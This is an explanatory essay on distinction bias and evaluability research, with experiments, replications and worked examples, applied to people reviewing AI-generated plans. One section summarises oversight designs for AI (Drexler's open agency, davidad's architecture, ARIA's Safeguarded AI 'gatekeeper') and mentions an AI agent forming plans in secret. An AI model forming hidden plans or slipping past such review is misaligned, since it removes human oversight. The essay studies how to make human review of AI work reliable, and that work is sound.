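# Distinction Bias When Reviewers Compare Proposed Futures Side by Side

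## Choosing between futures that people will live in one at a time

Distinction bias is an error people make when they compare options side by side: they tend to overestimate how much the differences will matter to someone who lives with only one of the options. Hsee and Zhang named the error in *Distinction Bias* (2004), using everyday examples such as jobs, houses and loudspeakers. The same error arises when a reviewer compares several proposed futures on behalf of the people affected, who will live in only one of them and rarely think about the rest.

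Hsee and Zhang distinguish two modes of evaluation. In joint evaluation, a person compares two or more options side by side. In separate evaluation, which they also call single evaluation, a person judges or lives with one option without the alternatives in view. People mostly choose in the joint mode and live in the separate one, though the two are ends of a continuum. A home buyer who views only one house will still compare it with her current home. After she moves in, she may occasionally think of a house she turned down or envy a neighbour's, but on most days she won't compare her house with any other. Residents of a chosen future would also compare it with alternatives some of the time, especially if the planners had published the ones they rejected.

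The paper opens with a woman choosing between two job offers, one for interesting work at $60,000 a year and one for tedious work at $70,000. She wants whichever will make her happier overall, so she has to predict how much the extra $10,000 and the more interesting work would each affect her happiness. Hsee and Zhang expect her to overestimate the effect of the money and to judge the effect of the work more or less correctly. When she compares the two salaries, $70,000 is plainly better, but once she is living on $60,000 with no other salary beside it, she will mostly notice that the pay is decent. Tedious work, however, would bore her even if she had no other job to compare it with.

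The argument depends on reference points, the levels above which a value feels good and below which it feels bad. Both salaries are presumably above the woman's reference point, so they differ only in degree. Interesting and tedious work are on opposite sides of one, so they differ in kind. Hsee and Zhang expect the bias for differences of degree, but little or none for differences of kind. They derive this from the curves that relate a value to how good it feels in each mode. Whether a given gap is a difference of degree or of kind depends on the person. If the woman regards $65,000 as the least that someone with her training should earn, $60,000 will disappoint her even without the other salary for comparison, and the two salaries will differ in kind.

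Overestimating a difference does not always lead to the wrong choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the higher salary would add 1 point to her happiness and the interesting work 3. If she predicts 2 points for the salary, she has doubled its effect but still takes the interesting job. If she predicts 4, she takes the tedious one and ends up 2 points worse off than she could have been, which is a mischoice because she wanted the better experience. For a reviewer, the bias is most dangerous when each plan is better in some ways and worse in others. When one plan is better on every count, a reviewer may exaggerate its lead and still choose correctly.

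### What makes a choice mistaken

Calling a choice a mistake requires a standard other than the choice itself. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, found one by separating several meanings of the word "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which economists infer from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to the person living it, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in the eighteenth century. Predicted utility is a belief about experienced utility. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so their decision utility is equal even though their experienced utility differs.

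In these terms, distinction bias is a gap between predicted and experienced utility, and a mischoice is a gap between decision utility and experienced utility. Kahneman and colleagues reject two standard arguments for ignoring experienced utility. The first is that nobody can observe or measure feelings. The second is that rational people who want to be happy will choose accordingly, so their choices already contain the information about experienced utility. But Kahneman and colleagues restrict their claim to situations in which a separate value judgment has made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and they accept that this leaves out some human outcomes.

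Distinction bias can affect a reviewer's judgment only where the reviewer is predicting how life in a proposed future will feel. A reviewer may also rank a plan low because it is unjust or closes off options for later generations, and may be right to do so even if the residents would feel no different.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explored basing economic appraisal on measured experience because people's forecasts contain systematic errors. This can work for a policy that some people already live under. But nobody lives in a proposed future yet, so its reviewers have to forecast, perhaps with the help of data on people in roughly similar conditions.

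### Other reasons why forecasts of feeling go wrong

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides such a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People can usually tell whether an event will please or hurt them. They are worse at predicting strength and duration, and their most common error is the impact bias, which is overestimating how much an event will affect their feelings. Reviewers have a harder task because they must predict other people's feelings. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a report on what these errors mean for donors and policymakers, describes how people estimate a blind person's happiness by the shortcut of imagining going blind themselves,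 which is not the same as being blind and used to it.

Hsee and Zhang propose adding distinction bias to an already long list of causes of misprediction. Three of the older causes are easy to confuse with it.

Neglecting adaptation is a different error from distinction bias. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes how an unexpected event that matters to a person first holds their attention and provokes a strong feeling, then comes to seem normal and loses much of its force once they have explained it. Forecasters leave this out, partly because the explaining is often quick and unconscious. For unpleasant events, *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) describes a "psychological immune system", a set of mental processes that soften distress. People are generally unaware of it, so they expect distress to last longer than it does. A person can make this mistake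 when considering a single future, and may even predict the first weeks correctly. Distinction bias comes from comparing futures and does not depend on the passage of time. If the theory is right, the larger salary should make less difference than expected from the first payday.

Another cause is focalism, or focusing on one event. A football fan who imagines the days after a big win thinks about the win and forgets the deadline at work and the car that needs repairs. Focalism, too, can occur when people consider only one event. When they compare several options, a related effect occurs, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the isolation effect. People disregard what the options share and concentrate on how they differ. Wilson and Gilbert apply this effect to predictions of feelings, for example when someone is choosing between houses on two different streets.

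Distinction bias is probably most similar to the isolation effect, and a side-by-side review could easily produce both. Under the isolation effect, a reviewer forgets about friendships and family life because they would be much the same under every plan. A reviewer who remembers them may still show distinction bias by misjudging how different two levels of income will feel.

Tastes also change between the forecast and the event. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people foresee the direction of such changes but underestimate their size. Someone planning a summer holiday in the middle of winter knows that July will be warm and still picks a place that is too hot. In their model, *u(c, s)* is the utility of consuming *c* in state *s*, where the state stands for whatever shapes a person's tastes at the time, such as hunger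 or habit. A person who is now in state *s′* predicts her utility in the future state *s* as

*ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)*, with *α* between 0 and 1.

The forecast is correct at *α* = 0, while at *α* = 1 she assumes that her future tastes will be exactly the same as they are today. The formula contains no second option, so projection bias, like neglected adaptation, can occur without any comparison. The two overlap because Loewenstein and colleagues treat underestimated adaptation as a form of projection bias. For futures that lie decades ahead, projection bias may be a bigger problem than distinction bias, because the residents will have grown used to conditions that the reviewer has never known.

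The same paper begins with Adam Smith, who traced much of the misery of human life to "over-rating the difference between one permanent situation and another". Any of the causes described here can produce that pattern, so an overestimate alone is weak evidence of distinction bias. A better test asks two groups of forecasters to predict the same feelings. Each forecaster in the first group sees all the options, and each in the second sees only one. If the first group overestimates the difference, while predictions in the second group differ by about the right amount, then comparing the options caused the error. The isolation effect could also explain that result. To distinguish it from distinction bias, one would check whether forecasters exaggerate only differences of degree, as Hsee and Zhang's theory implies, or any difference between the options.

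### AI systems that propose and people who choose

Some researchers in AI safety want people to choose among plans that AI systems have drawn up. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes that people state a goal as a prompt and generative models return a variety of plans. Independent critics help compare and select them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps that people can monitor and revise. The same very capable model could in principle fill several of these roles. Drexler offers this as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. He has in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. The scheme's appeal for safety is that people can read the plans and reject those that are poorly explained. Whoever selects a plan will usually be in joint evaluation, because the system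 generates many plans and discards most of them.

The mathematician and computer scientist David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, published a more detailed design, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, at the end of 2022. The system separates planning from acting, and both from modelling the world and finding out what people want. AI services help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Software then searches for policies, calculates each one's value to each stakeholder, and picks a compromise that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making it worse for another. Finally, the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, and decide whether to go ahead, for example by a weighted majority vote.

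At that last stage they compare two futures instead of ten, much like the home buyer with one house to view. The greater risk may come earlier. If people express their wishes by comparing imagined outcomes, an exaggerated contrast could be counted as a real preference, and voters might not catch the error at the end.

This design has since changed. In March 2024 davidad added a note calling the draft largely outdated and pointing to Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million has moved to mathematical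 tools for modelling and verification. She also considers timely international agreement on the original scheme, in which powerful AI would be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper", less likely than before. The initial focus is cybersecurity, which is far removed from having people vote on the world's future. But the programme still includes research on how groups of people can state, examine and combine their preferences, so the problem of human review remains.

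Dividing roles is now common in ordinary software. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes current agent systems as combinations of planning loops, verifiers, supervisors and other components. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) presents a system in which critics run on different models from the writers they check, and each critic can veto work in its own area. These critics pass or reject a piece of work without ranking it against others, which is closer to separate evaluation. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies this division of roles to superintelligent systems, using the delegation, accountability and review of human institutions as its model.

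Hsee and Zhang extend their argument to people who choose for others, such as policymakers. They argue that even a well-meaning official who shares the public's tastes may choose badly, because only the official compares the options. A reviewer of AI proposals is in the same position. For example, one plan for rebuilding a district might offer slightly larger flats, while another keeps old neighbours together. A reviewer comparing the drawings can easily see and measure the extra floor space, but residents may stop noticing it or never notice it at all.

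The evidence therefore has to show whether reviewers overweight differences that hardly matter once people live with them, and do so enough to choose the wrong plan. No published study appears to have tested this with futures proposed by AI systems. The existing experiments involve much smaller choices, and later researchers have only partly replicated their results.

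## Why comparison makes differences look larger

People sometimes prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they see each alone. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed that this happens because attributes differ in evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell how good a value is on its own. People who see a single option rely on the attributes they can judge, and a harder attribute counts for more once they have a second option to compare it with. Hsee and Zhang built their theory on this explanation.

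In one of Hsee's experiments, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagined owning a consulting firm that needed a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs in that time and had a 4.9 average. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. All of them stated the salary they would pay.

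In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with high grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with high grades. These students knew that a 4.9 grade average was excellent but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. When Hsee asked them to rate how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

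Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, reran the study with 896 American participants from the online platform Prolific. They adjusted the salaries for inflation and used an 11-point scale with steps of $10,000. People who saw only one candidate gave the one with high grades an average of 4.94 and the experienced one 3.89, a gap of about $10,000 a year. This gap was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 in the original study. People who saw both candidates gave them 4.90 and 4.80, so comparison nearly closed the gap but didn't reverse it. In the original 1996 study, people who saw both preferred the experienced candidate, but too weakly to rule out chance. In both studies, comparison mainly raised the offer to the experienced candidate, as Hsee's hypothesis implies. It is less certain whether comparison raises that offer enough to change which candidate is offered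 more. Wong and Feldman suspect that employers' preferences have shifted since the 1990s, and that the five-point grade scale may have confused Americans, who are used to four points.

Grades and experience differ in more ways than evaluability, so Hsee also changed how easy an attribute was to judge while keeping the options the same. In one study, 202 students valued one or both of two compact disc players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. The students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other students that distortion on most players ran from 0.002% to 0.012%, they offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw both ($222 against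 $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

This result is a problem for some rival explanations. One is that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they compare, but telling someone the range of distortion figures shouldn't change how important sound is to them. Another is a conflict between what people want and what they think they should choose. This fits a study in which 75% of participants who compared two settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for a neighbour to $500 each, while 71% of those who rated the settlements one at a time preferred the equal split. Hsee and colleagues accept that such a conflict may contribute when fairness is at stake. They object that nobody can say in advance whether an employer "should" prefer grades or experience, and that the conflict doesn't explain why range information removes a reversal. Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint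 evaluation versus single evaluation*, list other possible explanations, including a model with two modes of thinking. Comparison may also direct attention to the differences, or make some choices easier to justify.

A more direct test is to ask people how easy the judgment is when they compare options and when they judge them separately. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* asked this about three charity projects at different distances from their fundraising goals. Comparison made the need of the project closest to its goal easier to judge, but made no clear difference for the other two. It also widened the gap in rated need between the farthest and closest projects, from 0.25 points to 1.22. Nearly all of the widening came from a lower rating for the closest project, so the result fits the hypothesis for the project that became easier to judge.

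### How knowledge changes the response to a number

How strongly people respond to a single value depends on what they know about the scale. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate the academic potential of Jane, an imaginary foreign applicant, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam, and what they knew about the exam varied by group.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
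|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students with no reference information rated all four scores about the same, and the slight rise in their ratings could be due to chance. Those who knew the average gave similar low ratings to the two scores below it and similar high ratings to the two above. Only the students who knew the worst and best scores clearly distinguished all four. A graph of rating against score would show a nearly flat line for the first group, roughly a step for the second, and a steep slope for the third.

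The same attribute can be easy for one person to evaluate and hard for another. A traveller knows how much $50 is but may not know whether that is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. In a survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each respondent saw only one of these numbers of birds and did not know how many bird deaths would be a lot.

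The bird survey also shows that separate evaluation can be a poor standard. Saving 200,000 birds achieves much more than saving 2,000, even if donors feel equally pleased with either. Residents' indifference to an extra ten square metres matters more, because the space is partly meant to make their lives feel better.

### Two curves for the same attribute

Hsee and Zhang assume that, for most attributes, people know about as much as the students who knew Jane's exam average. They can tell whether a value is good or bad, but not exactly how good or bad. The curve for separate evaluation is therefore steep around the reference point and almost flat elsewhere. In joint evaluation, people can see that each value is better than the one below it, so the curve rises steeply and smoothly along its whole length.

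The curve may be steeper because comparison gives people a reference point that they lack when they see one option, as *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes. A flat of 60 square metres may seem adequate on its own but small next to one of 70. If the larger flat is the reference point, a difference of degree briefly looks like a difference of kind. People lose that reference point once they have moved in and no longer think about the larger flat.

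Both curves are simplifications. Someone who sees a single value still compares it with zero or a rough idea of what is normal, and will suspect that a score far above average is better than one just above it. The real curve for separate evaluation is therefore closer to an S than to a step. It is also flatter when people rely on feeling than when they calculate. *When Is More Better?* makes this point about judgments of size and quantity in general. Hsee and Zhang leave out loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please. Including it would make both curves steeper below the reference point.

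When an attribute is very familiar, people should rate it the same whether they see one value or several. Hsee and Zhang tested this by asking students how they would feel if a professor gave a book of their poems an A, B, C or D. Students who saw one grade gave almost the same answers as students who compared all four. Hsee and Zhang regard such attributes as exceptions.

According to the theory, predictions and choices usually follow the joint curve, while experience mostly follows the separate one. A forecaster could correct for the mismatch by asking how an option would feel to someone who had never seen the alternatives, but Hsee and Zhang argue that people don't do this spontaneously.

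Hsee and Zhang go beyond the original hypothesis, in which Hsee sorted attributes into hard and easy ones. They sort differences instead, and the same attribute can produce both kinds of difference, as salary could for the woman with two job offers. The two classifications often agree in practice. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, attributes that people can judge in isolation are often qualitative, while those that need a comparison are almost always quantitative.

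### When people overestimate a difference

Let x₁ and x₂ be two values of an attribute, with x₂ the better one. Write v_J for the joint curve and v_S for the separate curve. A person who compares the two values will overestimate how much the difference matters to someone living with only one of them if

v_J(x₂) − v_J(x₁) > v_S(x₂) − v_S(x₁).

Hsee and Zhang also state this condition in words, saying that the joint curve must be steeper than the separate curve between the two values. The condition concerns only the difference in happiness between the plans. A reviewer who overestimates residents' happiness by two points under both plans still predicts that difference correctly.

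In the simplest case, v_S equals −h below the reference point and +h above it, and v_J is a straight line with slope k. If both values are on the same side of the reference point, the right-hand side of the condition is zero. The left-hand side is k(x₂ − x₁), which is always positive, so people always overestimate a difference of degree. With a more realistic S-shaped v_S, they would overestimate it wherever v_S is flatter than v_J.

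If the values are on opposite sides, the right-hand side is 2h, the full height of the step. People then overestimate the difference only if k(x₂ − x₁) is greater than 2h. Suppose the step is 4 points high and the line rises half a point per unit. People would underestimate a difference of kind smaller than 8 units and overestimate a larger one. Predictions about differences of kind can therefore still be inaccurate. Hsee and Zhang claim only that people are unlikely to overestimate these differences, and that claim is most likely to hold for values fairly close to the reference point.

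Hsee and Zhang expect people to underestimate the difference between two values that differ in kind but are close together relative to the other values shown. In their experiment on book sales, people who compared four sales figures underestimated the difference between selling no copies and selling 80. A plausible reason is that people spread their ratings over the whole range of values, so each step gets only a small part of the rating scale. If so, adding an extreme plan to a review would make the gaps between the other plans look smaller, even though those plans had not changed.

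### When the wrong plan wins

A wrong forecast leads to a wrong choice only under certain conditions. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one of which looks ugly but sounds slightly better. Customers can hear the difference in the shop, so many may buy the ugly pair. At home they have nothing to compare the sound with, but they see the speakers every day.

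To state the conditions, suppose that option A is better on attribute x and option B is better on attribute y. Let v be the curves for x and w the curves for y, and assume that people judge an option by adding up its values. Someone comparing the options chooses A if A's lead on x looks bigger than B's lead on y:

v_J(x_A) − v_J(x_B) > w_J(y_B) − w_J(y_A).

B nevertheless gives the better experience if B's lead on y is the bigger one in separate evaluation:

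w_S(y_B) − w_S(y_A) > v_S(x_A) − v_S(x_B).

Choosing A is a mischoice when A looks better side by side but B would make the person happier once they live with it. Hsee and Zhang expect this when A's advantage is a difference of degree and B's is a difference of kind, as when A is a tedious job with higher pay and B is an interesting job with lower pay.

Let p be A's lead and q be B's lead in separate evaluation, both positive, and suppose that comparison multiplies them by a and b. A reviewer then wrongly chooses A only when q is greater than p but less than (a/b)p. If comparison inflates both leads equally, a/b is 1 and no value of q meets this condition, so a reviewer could double the importance of every difference and still rank the two plans correctly. The risk comes from exaggerating some differences more than others, and it is greatest when the real leads are close or the exaggeration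 is very uneven.

If there is no trade-off, the bias doesn't change the reviewer's choice. Suppose A is at least as good as B on both attributes and better on one. Neither curve falls as a value improves, so A's total can't be lower than B's in either mode. But if A costs more, there is a trade-off, and a reviewer who exaggerates A's lead may agree to pay too much for it.

In this invented example, people under Plan A would each have 70 square metres of living space and do assigned work. Under Plan B, they would each have 60 square metres and choose their own work. The joint values are a reviewer's predictions when seeing both plans, and the separate values are how residents would feel if they knew only their own plan.

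| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Space, joint evaluation | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Work, joint evaluation | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| **Total, joint evaluation** | **12.5** | **12.0** |
| Space, separate evaluation | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Work, separate evaluation | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| **Total, separate evaluation** | **11.1** | **13.4** |

The reviewer prefers Plan A by half a point, but residents would be 2.3 points better off under Plan B. The reviewer expects Plan A's extra space to be worth 2 points when it is worth 0.2, and Plan B's freedom to choose one's work to be worth 1.5 points when it is worth 2.5. Correcting either error alone would have changed the choice to Plan B, which would have won by half a point with the correct value for work or by 1.3 points with the correct value for space. So even exaggerating a benefit tenfold may not be enough to change a choice by itself.

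The result also depends on the residents' reference point for space. In the example, both 60 and 70 square metres are well above it. Suppose instead that everyone in the surrounding region has at least 65, so that 60 feels cramped. The separate value of Plan B's space then drops from 6.4 to 3.9, and its total falls to 10.9, below Plan A's 11.1. In that case the reviewer was right to prefer Plan A. A reviewer who knew the theory but not the residents might dismiss the extra space as a mere difference of degree and so undervalue it.

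### General evaluability theory

Hsee and Zhang later extended the idea beyond joint and separate evaluation. *General Evaluability Theory* (2010) describes when people respond to differences in something they care about, such as income or temperature, and when they misjudge how sensitive they or others will be. In Lu and Hsee's summary, evaluability depends jointly on the evaluation mode, the person's knowledge of the attribute, and whether the attribute is inherently evaluable or people have to learn what its values mean.

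The experiments on candidates, disc players and exam scores illustrate the first two factors, mode and knowledge. The third is whether people have a natural feeling for an attribute. A person in a cold room feels uncomfortable without a thermometer, a warmer room for comparison or any knowledge of the average temperature, but a computer buyer has to learn which processor speeds are good. People should be least sensitive to an attribute when they have no natural feeling for it, know little about the range of values and see only one value at a time.

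Distinction bias should therefore be small for attributes that residents would feel directly, such as pain, heat or lack of sleep, and larger for numbers whose meaning people have to learn. Many attributes, including living space, are a mix of the two. People have to learn what 60 square metres means, but anyone can feel crowded, and a household with ten square metres less might notice the difference every morning when two people need the same room.

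A reviewer's predictions depend on what the reviewer knows, but how residents' lives feel depends on what the residents know, which may be more or less. Hsee's disc-player study suggests that people who see a single option but know the range can judge it much as if they were comparing options. A reviewer who looked at one plan at a time, but knew the range of living space across all the plans, might therefore exaggerate small differences almost as much as one who saw the plans side by side. Hsee did not measure how much anyone enjoyed the disc players, so the study can't show which of the valuations was closer to experience.

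*The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) reports two experiments on how a reference point affects people's evaluations when they see only one case. Participants evaluated scenarios with positive or negative wording and larger or smaller numbers. Some also saw a base rate, meaning the usual level, as a reference point. The base rate made people's evaluations respond more to the size of the numbers but did not reduce the effect of the wording. Telling reviewers the current average would probably help them interpret a figure, but they might still react differently to "90% keep their homes" and "10% lose their homes".

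The second experiment varied the base rate. Evaluations depended strongly on how a number compared with the base rate, which supports the idea of a reference point. But the number's absolute size also mattered, so the curve for separate evaluation is not a pure step. Differences of degree can matter somewhat even to people who see only one value, and how much they matter has to be measured for each attribute.

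## Experiments on predicted happiness, and their replication

Hsee and Zhang tested whether people's answers follow the two curves by asking 249 students at a large university in the American Midwest to imagine that writing poems was their favourite hobby and that they were trying to sell a book of their poems on campus. Fifty students read four scenarios, in which 0, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought the book so far. The instructions encouraged them to compare the scenarios and then predict how they would feel in each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). The other students each read only one scenario and rated how they would feel in it.

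In this table of the average ratings, each rise is the increase from the row above.

| Buyers | Joint evaluation | Rise | Separate evaluation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | | 2.18 | |
| 80 | 3.34 | 1.68 | 7.14 | 4.96 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 2.92 | 7.57 | 0.43 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 2.28 | 7.86 | 0.29 |

Students who compared the scenarios expected to be 5.20 points happier with 240 buyers than with 80. Among students who each saw only one scenario, the difference was 0.72 points. Hsee and Zhang treat the variation between the three groups with buyers as chance. Comparing the scenarios therefore made the difference between 80 and 240 buyers look about seven times as large.

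Comparison had the opposite effect on the difference between no buyers and 80 buyers, which is a difference in kind. Ratings of these two outcomes differed by 4.96 points among students who each saw one scenario, but by only 1.68 points, about a third as much, among those who saw all four.

Most of the difference between the two modes comes from the scenario with 80 buyers. Students who saw it alone rated it 7.14, while those who saw it next to the others rated it 3.34, well below the midpoint of the scale. For the other three scenarios, the two modes never differed by more than 1.31 points. Selling 80 copies of one's own poems is good news to someone who has seen no other figure, but it looks poor beside 240. Comparison seems to have moved the reference point as well as making the curve steeper.

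This could mislead anyone deciding whom to help. Suppose 80 extra buyers could go to either a student who has none or one who already has 80. By the joint ratings, the second student would gain more happiness (2.92 points against 1.68), but by the separate ratings, the first would gain more than ten times as much (4.96 against 0.43). A reviewer comparing plans to give a town zero, one, two or three clinics might likewise undervalue the first clinic and overvalue the third. This example extrapolates from poems to public services, and the students in the experiment only rated feelings rather than allocating anything.

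The experiment has two weaknesses. First, nobody sold a book, so the separate ratings are also guesses about an imaginary situation. The results show that people answer differently when they see one scenario instead of four, but not which answer is closer to how a poet would feel. Second, the joint ratings are spread quite evenly from one end of the scale to the other. Equal spacing between the lowest and highest ratings would have put them 2.29 points apart, and the actual gaps were close to that. Some students may have assumed that an experimenter who asks them to compare four scenarios wants four clearly different answers.

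### Predicted and real feelings about reading words

The second experiment partly addressed both weaknesses, because some participants reported feelings they had just had. Its four tasks were to read 25 negative words such as "hatred" and "loss", 10 negative words, 10 positive words such as "love" and "win", and 25 positive words. Hsee and Zhang divided 360 students into nine groups of about 40. One group compared all four tasks and predicted how they would feel after each. Four groups each did one task and then rated how they felt. The last four groups each heard about one task and predicted how they would feel after it.

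| Task | Predicted in joint evaluation | Rise | Felt after doing one task | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 negative words | 3.33 | | 4.64 | |
| 10 negative words | 4.00 | 0.67 | 4.62 | −0.02 |
| 10 positive words | 6.03 | 2.03 | 6.69 | 2.07 |
| 25 positive words | 6.73 | 0.70 | 6.27 | −0.42 |

The students who compared the tasks expected the longer negative list to make them unhappier than the shorter one, and the longer positive list to make them happier. Those who read the lists felt much the same whatever the length. The longer positive list left them slightly less happy, though that difference could be due to chance. The students who compared the tasks were almost exactly right about the difference between 10 negative words and 10 positive ones, which is a difference in kind.

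That accuracy is evidence against the idea that people who rate several things at once simply spread their answers over the scale. The joint predictions for the four word lists covered 3.40 points, half the spread for the four sales figures. The accuracy is also evidence against the isolation effect, because a forecaster who concentrated on whatever differs between the options should have exaggerated the contrast between sad and happy words at least as much as that between short and long lists.

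Unlike the readers, the joint forecasters had seen all four tasks and had done none of them. The people who predicted their feelings about a single task had not done it either, but Hsee and Zhang report that these single-task predictions resembled the readers' real feelings and differed from the joint predictions. This suggests that the joint forecasters did not go wrong only because they didn't know what reading 25 gloomy words is like. Hsee and Zhang plot the single-task predictions on a graph without printing the averages, so it is hard to judge how closely they match the readers' feelings.

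If the match was close, neither inexperience nor a failure to foresee adaptation can explain the error. A failure to foresee adaptation should have misled people predicting their feelings about one task just as much. A clean test of distinction bias has to compare both kinds of forecast with real feelings, and this is the only one of the two experiments that does.

The numbers are less decisive than they look, though, because each real gap compares two groups of about 40 different people, and the published test statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points either way. The readers of 25 negative words could therefore have been as much as 0.67 points unhappier than the readers of 10, just as the forecasters expected, without the experiment detecting it. The positive words provide better evidence, because even at the favourable end of the margin, the longer list would have made people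 only about a quarter of a point happier, well short of the predicted 0.70. The poem experiment doesn't have this problem, since its joint and separate gaps differ by several points.

The feelings were also mild and brief. The average ratings stayed within about two points of the middle of the scale, and reading a short list of words takes about a minute. People live with a home or a job for years, so they have much more time to notice a shortcoming or to stop noticing it.

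### Later attempts to repeat the results

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated both experiments with 824 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The poem experiment reproduced the original pattern. People who compared the scenarios overestimated the difference between 80 and 160 buyers and between 160 and 240, but not between none and 80. In the word experiment, which did not reproduce the original pattern, participants in joint evaluation did not consistently overpredict how much the length of a list would matter, whether the words were positive or negative. Anvari and colleagues describe their overall support for distinction bias as mixed.

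Their participants copied and pasted the words, whereas the students in the original experiment read them, and this may have changed the result. Copying 25 words is more work than copying 10, and people who are paid by the task may well mind. If so, the length of the list would affect how they felt, and a forecaster who expected a difference would be right. Copying could also draw attention away from what the words mean. The original finding may also have been partly luck, which would not be surprising given its margin of error. Since both the task and the type of participant changed, it is difficult to choose between these explanations.

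The poem experiment replicated, but it involves only imagined outcomes. The word experiment, which measured how people felt, did not replicate. So there is good evidence that people predict larger differences when they see several outcomes than when they see one. Distinction bias is an error about experience only if the smaller differences are correct, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Hsee and Zhang also measured real feelings in an experiment with chocolates, which Anvari and colleagues did not repeat.

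The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of attempts to repeat published studies, lists only this one replication of Hsee and Zhang's paper and records the outcome as mixed. The index may have missed others, but if it is nearly complete, researchers have rarely tested the central claim about experience since 2004.

In related work from 1998, Hsee described a "less is better" effect, in which people who see one option at a time sometimes value the lesser one more. For example, they thought the giver of a $45 scarf was more generous than the giver of a $55 coat. People who see both options should prefer the more valuable one. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the studies with 403 participants in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference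 talk on this replication, gives the effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Hsee's 1998 studies | Less is better, original | Less is better, repeated | More is better, original | More is better, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | | |
| Study 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Study 4 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising preference for less in separate evaluation appeared in all three studies. The seemingly obvious preference for more in joint evaluation was weak in one study and almost absent in the other. The size of the drop from the original joint-evaluation results is approximate, because the original and repeated figures use slightly different formulas. The talk concludes that Hsee's explanation of the effect may be wrong even though the effect is real. Wong and Feldman's rerun of the study of two programmers showed a similar imbalance between separate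 and joint evaluation.

This is hard to reconcile with distinction bias, which assumes that people respond strongly to differences when they compare options. The poem experiment fits that assumption, and Anvari and colleagues confirmed its result. One plausible reason for the contrast is that the four poem scenarios differ only in a single number, while the programmer experiment required people to weigh one programmer's greater experience against the other's better grades. Competing plans for a town or a country differ in many respects at once, so a reviewer would probably exaggerate any one difference by less than the factor of seven in the poem experiment.

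### Whether similar ratings mean similar feelings

Both experiments compare ratings from different groups of people, which can be badly misleading, as the psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed in his 1999 paper *How to Show That 9 > 221*. He asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 for "very very small" to 10 for "very very large". One group rated 9 and another rated 221, and the average rating for 9 was higher, though presumably nobody believed that 9 is the larger number. Birnbaum suggested that people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

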